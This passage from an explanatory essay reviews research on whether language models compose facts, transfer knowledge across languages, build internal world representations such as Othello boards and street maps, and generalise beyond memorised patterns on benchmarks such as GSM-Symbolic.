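Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured how much networks of different sizes could learn. They inferred that a network has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but only once if it writes out the steps. However, their probes found no evidence of the duplicates.

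Running layers twice may not be enough in ordinary pretraining. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) note that controlled studies usually train a network to predict only the answer, whereas a language model trains on every token. They designed networks that pass the link to the second run as an input token. Two of the three versions answered new combinations almost perfectly when trained only on answers. When the training covered every token, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the network could still recall both facts.

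Language models can still sometimes join facts internally. Balesni and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion weights invented facts, such as someone's favourite programming language. They then asked questions that combined one of these facts with one from pretraining, such as who created that language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without written steps. Results are harder to interpret when both facts are real. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" simply because her name and the country often occur together.

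Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tried to prevent this by linking unrelated facts, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Without written steps, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-fact questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-fact questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four. The two higher scores depended on adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer but give the network more room to compute, and they raised Gemini's two-fact score from 46% to 60%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, which leaves a small chance that some reasoning went unseen.

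Models seem to need a lot of training to combine facts, even when the facts are in the prompt. For a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu pretrained models with up to 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens or more. The test prompt gave the birth years of three people (Ann was born in 1987, for example) and then said which other people were born in the same years (Bob in the same year as Ann). The model had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added.

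Writing out the steps solves much of the problem for someone asking a question, but it doesn't change what the model has stored. Training a model on two facts from separate documents doesn't teach it what follows from them. The model will work that out only if something in its input leads it to combine the facts.

### Language

Liu and colleagues found that English helped their model recall some facts that were rare in other languages. They couldn't measure how much each exposure in English was worth, because real facts occur in many languages at once. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, solved this problem with 2,048 invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". They pretrained models on equal amounts of two languages and inserted each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, using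 every combination of these numbers. They then fitted the equation

accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

Here β_A is the accuracy gained from one exposure in the language of the question, and β_B is the accuracy gained from one exposure in the other language. The score is

100 × β_B / β_A

averaged over both directions. At 100%, a fact learned in Arabic is as useful for answering in English as one learned in English, and at 0% it is no use at all. Because the score is a ratio, a model doesn't get a higher one just by learning all facts better. It is approximate, since it fits a straight line to learning that in fact slows down as exposures add up.

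For English and Arabic, a model with 360 million weights scored 0.9%, meaning that it would take about 110 exposures to a fact in one language, on average, to match a single exposure in the other. With 7 billion weights, the score was 5.9%, or about 17 exposures. English and Russian scored 1.9% in the smaller model. Gaber and colleagues tried mixing words from both languages in the same text, and separately trained the model to represent matching passages alike. Neither method raised the score above 2.5%.

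Arabic differs from English in script, grammar and vocabulary, any of which might be responsible. To remove these differences, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that had no tokens in common. They gave every token a second number, so a word that was token 500 in the first copy might be token 66,036 in the second. The text was otherwise ordinary English, cut into tokens at the same places. The score was −2.6%, and −1.5% for a model with 7 billion weights. Negative scores here are measurement noise around zero. Even when both copies contained the same documents, apart from the invented facts, the score was −0.1%. The network had learned English twice, with a similar structure each time, without matching the words of one copy to those of the other.

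The researchers then forced the two versions of each token to share part of their embedding, the vector that represents a token when it enters the network, and varied how much they shared. The score was 8.6% with 20% of the embedding shared and 82.7% with 50%, and it approached 100% as the sharing became complete. When the two embeddings started out identical but were free to change, the score was 78.6%, so training made some of the matching embeddings diverge.

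Based on these results, Gaber and colleagues tried a remedy for real languages. They replaced each Arabic word with its English dictionary translation but kept the Arabic word order, which produced text like "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". The English–Arabic score rose from 0.9% to 12.6% in the small model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the large one. For English and Russian it rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. Shared tokens help only if they have the same meaning in both languages. Shuffling the dictionary, so that Arabic words became unrelated English words, brought the English–Arabic score down to 3.0%, and spelling Arabic in Latin letters brought it to −0.3%.

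### Tied to wording, or badly encoded?

The results from the two copies of English could support either of two conclusions. The network's knowledge may be tied to wording, so that it stored the fact about Cultramive as a relation between tokens and could not answer the same question in different tokens. Or the problem may be how engineers turn text into numbers. The same kind of network shared facts almost perfectly once matching words had matching embeddings, so it could store a fact in a form that both copies could use.

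The second conclusion is right about the two copies but not about everything else. Even with word-by-word translation, a foreign exposure was worth only about an eighth of a native one for Arabic and under a quarter for Russian. Some of that shortfall may come from a crude dictionary and some from grammar. The reversal experiments used the same tokens in both directions, so a better encoding of words would not have helped. In all these failures, training stores a fact in the form that prediction required, and other forms become available only if something in the data or the design connects them.

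It is also unclear how far the language results apply to the largest models. Gaber and colleagues used small models and kept translations of the same document out of the English and Arabic training text, whereas the web contains many. Repeating the experiment on a leading commercial model would require control over its pretraining. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) instead tested five finished reasoning models, the largest with 235 billion weights, on local knowledge from around the world. After adjusting for how well each model understood the question's language, they found that accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when that language shared a script with the language the fact came from. Sharing a language family made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues had seen a similar pattern during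 pretraining. Recall kept improving in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, and levelled off early in Greek.

Names account for part of the gap. When Bandarkar and colleagues gave the largest model the key name in its original language, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions that crossed scripts but did not rise on the others. Training two of the models to consider how a name might have changed in translation also brought modest gains, which means that the models had stored some facts they were failing to retrieve. Gaber and colleagues point out that when a model learns the same fact separately in each language, such repairs cannot recover the extra training time and storage it has already used.

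## Whether models represent the things that texts describe

A model could pass every test of rewording, reversal and translation and still contain only well-connected facts about words. A stronger claim is that its internal activity represents the things the words describe. If so, after the model processes "Ann put the keys in the drawer", some part of the network would record where the keys are. Researchers can test for this more directly than in a person, because they can record and change every number in a network while it runs.

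### Reading a feature, then changing it

Take the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" again, and the hypothesis that a model represents its subject as plural. Millière and Buckner use this case to explain a test with two parts. A researcher runs the model on many sentences, labels each subject as singular or plural, and records the vector x that one layer produces at a chosen word. The researcher then trains a probe on the labelled vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a list of numbers w and a single number b, and computes

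w · x + b

A positive result means "plural" and a negative one "singular". If the probe also gets new sentences right, the vector carries information about number.

The model may not use this information, however. Its vectors contain information about much of the input, including details that never affect the output, and a complex enough probe can compute an answer that the network itself never does. The second part of the test is therefore an intervention. The researcher shifts the vector until the probe's output is "singular", changes as little else as possible, and lets the model continue the text. If the model now gives a higher probability to "is" than to "are", it was using that information.

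Many philosophers add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a cell in a frog's brain fires at flies and occasionally at bees. If the cell represented whatever made it fire, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. The usual solution is to appeal to the cell's function: evolution preserved it because it helped frogs catch flies, so firing at a bee is an error. Training can similarly give functions to a network's internal states by keeping those that help with the task. Millière and Buckner also describe how to look for such errors. If a model puts a plural verb after a singular subject and the probe reads "plural", shifting the vector to "singular" should correct the verb.

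### Othello from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello to test whether a network could represent a situation in addition to grammar. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds a square, since a disc that was black three moves ago may now be white.

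The researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. It had one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move, and no information about the rules or about which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, they trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

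In the trained network, linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong on at least 20% of squares, but a two-layer probe was wrong on only 1.7%. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong on 47%. The two-layer probe was wrong on only about 26% even in an untrained network with random weights, because some information about the moves survives random mixing. The evidence that the network learned to represent the board is therefore the drop from 26% to 1.7%.

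Li and colleagues then chose a square and adjusted the network's activity until the probe read a different state there. They had to repeat the change in successive layers, because the network could otherwise restore the original colour. Across 1,000 positions, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, against 2.68 without the intervention. On 1,000 other boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, against 2.59. The network's moves depended on the board it represented, even when that board could not have come from its training data.

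The need for a complex probe left some doubt about whether the model itself represented the board. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare the sceptic's position to the point that an informed analyst could recover jet streams from a climate model's numbers even if no variable in the model stands for a jet stream. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed much of this doubt by changing the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes could read the board almost perfectly, and adding or subtracting vectors was enough to control the moves. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Yuan and Søgaard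 (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found very similar board representations in larger and more recent models.

Later work, which both Beckmann and Queloz and Millière and Buckner discuss, found that the network works out the board using a large collection of local rules, rather than the single general rule for flipping discs that a programmer would write. One rule updates particular squares only when a player moves at A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common late in the game, such as those at the edge. In the last few moves, the network seems to rely less on its representation of the board.

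Whether Othello-GPT has a world model depends on the definition. It meets a minimal definition because it has an internal structure that matches the board and relies on that structure to choose legal moves. It probably doesn't meet a stricter definition that requires a single consistent set of rules. There is also no evidence that it uses this structure to plan ahead by playing out future moves.

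### A map of Manhattan

Researchers have found map-like structure in ordinary language models too. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes on Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and found directions in its internal activity that corresponded to latitude, longitude and historical periods. Their result shows that the model contains this information. But texts about neighbouring towns mention many of the same roads and rivers, so a network might place the towns' names close together without using that arrangement to work out a distance or a route. Millière and Buckner say it is controversial whether language models make use of their correspondences with real places.

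Researchers can check whether a network trained only on journeys uses its map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and the compass direction of every move, but no map of the 4,580 intersections. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on approximately shortest routes, and a third on random walks. All three gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new trips, and the first found the shortest route 97% of the time.

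Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal moves is weak evidence that a model represents the board. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Their stricter test uses pairs of different routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination still ahead. Any directions that are possible after one route must be possible after the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks trained on shortest and approximately shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The researchers also mapped the streets implied by the random-walk network's directions. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other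 streets. When they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The weakness led to invalid routes when the researchers forced detours. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route network's moves with random legal ones cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk network did much better, with 74% of its routes still valid when three-quarters of its moves were replaced.

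In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity over visits to it and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction in the vector space. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. They could also calculate latitude and longitude very accurately from these directions.

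To test whether the network used this map, the researchers placed a taxi one move from its destination and edited the network's activity to put the taxi at another intersection, also one move away but on a different side. In 93% of 200 such cases, the network chose the move that would have been right from the false position. It chose that move only 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit. The network had also learned the streets. For 77% of the streets the researchers tested, inserting an intersection and then a move increased the activity for the correct next intersection the most.

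This network had a good map but gave impossible directions because it sometimes misidentified its position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its vector space, so the vectors that represent them overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network then picks a move that is legal only there. This happened mainly late in long journeys that were still far from their destination. The test journeys covered a median of 32 moves, whereas training journeys started 9 moves from their goal. When Beckmann and colleagues continually strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%.

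The original conclusion still holds for the other two networks. The same method reliably identified only 13% and 17% of the intersections, and the networks almost never reached their destination when heavily diverted. They had learned roughly which way the destination lay, but not much of the map. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on random games coped almost perfectly with forced changes of move, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Sensible routes and expert games follow familiar patterns, so a network can predict them while knowing less about what lies outside those patterns. People also write with purposes, so the success of networks trained on random moves may be a poor guide to what a language model learns from the web.

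Vafa and colleagues tested language models on one kind of situation described in words, the seating of three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, scoring only 0.21 for consistency. Newer models may do better. The result also comes from GPT-4's answers alone, and the Manhattan case shows how misleading such evidence can be about what a network represents.

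### Gravity from orbits

A network that represents a domain well may still lack the principles that govern it. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shape of their orbits, but Isaac Newton found a law of force that explained the shape and applied to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions to see whether it would learn Newton's law. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

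The researchers then trained it further on a small sample of gravitational forces and looked at how it filled in the rest. A learner with little data has to rely on its existing assumptions, so its guesses reveal what those assumptions are. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have found it easy to learn

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Instead, its guesses were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to describe the guesses, and it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law every time.

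Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they gave Othello networks further training to output the board. The networks often output a wrong board that still had the right legal moves. They had originally been trained only to predict moves, so they could treat boards that allowed the same moves alike. Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the Manhattan network, where intersections with the same exits had similar vectors. But that network could still distinguish those intersections, so grouping situations by what can happen next doesn't rule out an accurate map.

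*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring positions started out no more related than any other two, much like the matching words in Gaber and colleagues' two copies of English. Even after training, the network's arrangement of positions was so distorted that a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. A network is unlikely to find a law that depends on distances if it can't recover them reliably.

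Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Given a long record of past positions, the networks fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler would have done. When the researchers restricted the input to the most recent positions, the networks formed representations of force. A short input favours Newton's law because, if the time steps are short, the law needs only the current position and the previous one to determine the next.

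So prediction can lead a network to a physical law, but people chose the short input knowing that it suited the law they wanted the network to find. Liu and colleagues reply that their changes assume very little about gravity, which is fair, since many physical processes depend only on the recent past. It's less clear what the equivalent changes would be for a corpus that describes physics, law and family quarrels in the same tokens.

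### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as seeing connections and distinguish three kinds that a language model might have. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them.

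Their main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. In 2024 Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that separates a model's overlapping activity into individual features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in pictures, and in descriptions that didn't name it, so it linked descriptions that have few words in common. Its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," showing that the feature affected what the model wrote.

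They draw a principle from a much smaller network, which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a circle of 113, the way hours add on a 12-hour clock. On this circle 55 + 71 = 13, because the count starts again from 0 when it reaches 113. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on only some of them. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the rest rose to almost 100%.

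The researchers worked out how. The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then adds two angles using rules from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score that behaves like

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over five values of k, each for a circle that turns at a different speed. For 55 + 71 and c = 13, the term a + b − c equals 113, so every cosine is 1. On the slowest circle, where k = 1, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. On a circle with k = 40, it would score −0.61. Some wrong answers further away also score highly on fast circles, but they differ from circle to circle, so only the correct answer scores highly on all five.

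At points during training, the researchers disabled either this calculation or everything else in the network, and measured how well the network still performed. The calculation had formed gradually while the network was still relying on memorised sums. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as training removed the memorised sums. This happened only when training included a penalty on large weights, which favours compact solutions. In the terms of Chen and colleagues' example of falling objects, the network began as LOOK-UP and ended as something like EQUATION, without being given the formula.

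Large language models use principles of this kind alongside memorised cases. Beckmann and Queloz describe such a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that vary in quality and run in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that estimates the total at around 92 and others that work out its last digit, and together they give 95. When the model names Michael Jordan's sport, one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" by favouring sports in general, while another responds to his name by favouring basketball.

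Parallel mechanisms can also interfere with one another. Researchers found a circuit that evaluates syllogisms by their logical form, but other parts of the model respond to whether the statements are plausible and can outweigh it. This makes the model less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that finding a good mechanism in a model doesn't justify trusting the model's answers, because a worse mechanism may determine the output. People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people are better at overriding them and looking for a single explanation.

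### Whether models have beliefs

If different mechanisms in a model favour different answers, it's unclear what the model as a whole takes to be true. Millière and Buckner discuss a proposal by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who set four conditions for an internal state to count as something like a belief:

- Accuracy: the state should generally track what is true.
- Coherence: it should fit logically with the model's other such states.
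- Uniformity: the same method should be able to read it in different subject areas.
- Use: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes that other researchers had trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia. Such a probe could easily classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, because the sentence is still about Paris being a capital. The probes' outputs were therefore incoherent, but this doesn't prove that the models lack beliefs, since a better probe might find a state that handles negation correctly.

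Simon Goldstein and Levinstein argue that evidence from probes and interventions shows that language models have real internal representations. They are less sure that these amount to beliefs, because a model may answer the same question differently when the prompt changes. People are inconsistent too, but we ordinarily expect a belief to stay the same when a question is rephrased. Measuring how strongly a model believes something is harder still. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street point out that the probability of a token is not the same as confidence in a claim, since a model can express one claim in many ways.

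Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think the question can be answered without better probes. Chatbot users constantly say that a chatbot answered a question, and they mean it literally. Cappelen and Dever take this judgement to be as reliable for chatbots as it is for people. Answering a question, they argue, requires beliefs and intentions, so good grounds for saying that a model answers are also grounds for saying that it believes things. The weak point is the step from the everyday word to the full set of mental states. Viewers of *Jeopardy!* also said that Watson answered "Toronto", but few would have concluded that it believed Toronto was an American city.

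## How tests separate general ability from memorised patterns

Researchers could disable either the general rule or the memorised sums in the network that adds on a circle, which let them separate the two. Outsiders can't do this with most leading commercial models because the companies keep the weights private, so outsiders have to infer from a model's answers whether it has general ability or has processed something similar before.

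### The stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the sceptical view its slogan, "stochastic parrot", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning".

BERT, a Google language model released in 2018, set records on several tests of language understanding and common sense. Other researchers then removed accidental cues to the right answers from the test data and showed that models had been relying on them. Bender and colleagues cite this as part of their case that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in such systems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell draws a similar warning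 from Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements its questioners made without realising it. But finding that one system used cues on one test is little evidence that a later system does so on a better test, so researchers have to check each time.

Bender also made a stronger claim in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports Bender saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and comparing the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock answers. Taken literally, this is wrong, because random answers would not have given GPT-5 its scores on facts from Wikipedia. A more charitable reading is that the pretraining objective has no term for truth, but a model trained on that objective can still be right very often.

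The slogan "stochastic parrot" now stands for several different claims. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, says it began as shorthand for a broad critique of the scale of language models, the sources of their data and the harms of humanlike text. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes seven claims that people use it to make. One is that a language model only counts which words tend to follow others. The essay considers this refuted by the internal representations that researchers have found. Another is that to reason, one must be answerable to other people for what one says. No test score could refute this, because it concerns a model's social standing. A third is that models' apparent reasoning is a surface pattern that will collapse when questions move away from the training data. This claim leads to testable predictions,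 and most of the tests below examine it.

### Lookup tables and interpolation

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of a machine without general ability. It stores all possible conversations, finds what the user has typed, and returns the stored reply, so it converses as intelligently as a person. Block wanted to show that an unintelligent machine could pass Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

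Nobody could build this machine, because even if every point in a conversation had only ten sensible next words, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Language models are not lookup tables of this kind. Their weights have room for only a small part of their training data and, as Millière and Buckner point out, the models produce text that is not in that data.

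A more careful sceptic says that models interpolate, which means they make predictions for cases similar to many of their training examples. Extrapolation means making predictions where there are few or no such examples. A model trained on thousands of problems about trains leaving two stations can interpolate an answer for two new speeds, but the sceptic predicts that it will fail on a problem with an unfamiliar structure.

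The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar to the training data. If similarity means shared wording, a paraphrase is already somewhat dissimilar, and models handle paraphrases well. If it means a related method of solution, almost all school mathematics and much research are similar to something in the training data. A sceptic who chooses the measure after seeing the result can describe any success as interpolation between training examples.

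Millière and Buckner discuss a distinction, drawn by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that is easier to test. Some computations depend on their particular content, as when someone completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Others apply the same procedure to any content, as when someone infers *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". A test for general procedures should therefore keep the procedure the same and change the content.

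### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists use "performance" for what someone does on a particular occasion and "competence" for the underlying ability. Performance doesn't always reflect competence. A student who has seen the exam paper may get full marks without knowing the subject, and one who knows the subject may fail because the paper is badly printed.

A test is contaminated when its questions, or material very like them, are in a language model's training data. This can happen without anyone cheating. Researchers publish a test online, people discuss the questions and post solutions, and companies later collect those pages for a corpus. Removing exact copies still leaves reworded questions and translated answers. One precaution is to write new questions and keep them private. GSM1K is a private set written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of more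 than 8,000 school mathematics problems.

A model can also fail a test because of how it receives the question, as a student might with a badly printed exam paper. Models receive text as tokens rather than letters, so if a model miscounts the p's in "unhappiness", the cause may be this encoding rather than an inability to count.

Asking a model to show its working doesn't fully solve the problem. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Some models even did better after training on nonsensical steps.

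### Altered word problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) is the best-known attempt to separate ability from familiarity in mathematics. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates in which the names and numbers could vary, generated 50 versions of each, and compared 25 models' scores on the 5,000 new questions with their scores on the originals.

If a model applies a general method, changing a name in a question from Sophie to Oliver, or a number from 31 to 44, should make little difference to its score. But 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new versions, which suggests that the originals were in their training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between sets of questions that needed the same steps. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored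 about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But the average drop was negligible for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models.

The researchers also changed the length of the problems. In one problem, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. In a longer version, the price falls again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25% discount, so the same call costs $18. Accuracy fell as the researchers added clauses. This is weak evidence of pattern matching, since anyone who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them on longer problems.

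Adding irrelevant information reduced accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185. Accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, and substantially even for o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. Putting eight worked versions of the same problem in the prompt, without the irrelevant remark, usually didn't help. Ordinary school problems usually require every number they give, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to turn certain kinds of statement into operations.

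They hypothesise that language models replicate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, argue that the drops from changing names and numbers don't support such a general conclusion. They repeated that part of the study on 20 of the original models, leaving out OpenAI's, and fitted an equation to each model's answers:

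log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u + b·V + c·D

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, a is a baseline, and u allows for some questions being harder than others. V is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original. D measures the size of the numbers by adding up their base-10 logarithms. The kiwi problem has 44 and 58 written in digits, so its D is about 3.4. Changing them to 440 and 580 would raise D to 5.4. If alteration itself lowers a model's accuracy, b should be clearly negative even after allowing for u and D.

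Without D in the equation, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals, though Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match them. Adjusting for this difference removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was also not significant under any of four other formats for the worked examples in the prompt, such as plainer wording or Python code.

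A non-significant result doesn't prove that alteration had no effect, especially with only 100 original questions. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant remarks, which had caused the largest drops. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), which altered GSM8K questions in other ways, found that every model it tested scored lower on the altered versions, even when they required the same number of steps. Changing a problem therefore lowered the scores of many models of that period, but swapping names and numbers lowered them less, and less consistently, than the original study suggested.

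Stronger models now handle most of these changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, at increasing intensity. Adding distracting text caused performance to collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models also handled most changes of format and wording. The kiwi result is therefore evidence about the models of 2024 and doesn't establish a permanent limit of training on text.

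The remaining errors seem to come more from setting up a problem than from calculating. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) compared ordinary written reasoning with a method in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it. The program method was less robust when names and numbers changed. At this level the model could already do the arithmetic, and if it misunderstood the question, the computer carried out the wrong calculation.

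### Unfamiliar rules and unlikely answers

A more demanding test changes a rule that almost every text follows. In ordinary arithmetic 47 + 35 is 82, but in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, it is 83. Someone who understands carrying can do both, though the second takes more care. Wu, Qiu and colleagues built eleven such tasks for *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), each with a familiar version and an unfamiliar one. GPT-4 and other models of the time were much worse at the unfamiliar versions but could often still do them, so they had learned something more general than a list of sums, though not the fully general rule.

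McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on tasks where the rule stayed the same but the likelihood of the answer varied. One task in their paper, *Embers of Autoregression*, was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Hello" becomes "Uryyb". Decoding requires no knowledge of English, so a short program would decode sense and nonsense equally well. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the hidden text was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one.

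This result is evidence that pretraining affects abilities that have little to do with predicting ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues avoided the redescription fallacy by using the training objective to predict where a model would fail and then testing the prediction. Still, 13% on improbable text is far above chance, since a random guess at a whole sentence is almost never right. GPT-4 had partly learned the procedure, but its tendency to produce likely words often overrode it.

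Researchers who train their own models can control more strictly what the models have already seen. They might include phrases like "on the table" only after the object of a sentence, as in "Emma saw the cup on the table", and then test whether a model can handle "The cup on the table fell". According to Millière and Buckner, standard networks were almost perfect at using known words in new places but failed almost completely when the structure was new. Later researchers traced part of this failure to the training examples, which had accidentally linked certain structures to certain positions. The networks had learned those links, and they did significantly better when researchers removed the links without changing the meaning of the examples. The choice of examples can therefore make a model appear to lack general ability as well as appear to have it.

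Millière and Buckner report that some models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variations of the trick question "What is heavier: a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?" A small change to the riddle can make the familiar answer wrong while leaving most of the words in place.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

School exams often test a concept with only a few questions. This works for people because their misunderstandings follow known patterns, so someone who answers well-chosen questions correctly has usually grasped the idea. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) argues that it may not work for models, which can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would. The paper calls a correct test answer that hides a misunderstanding a "potemkin", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress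 Catherine the Great.

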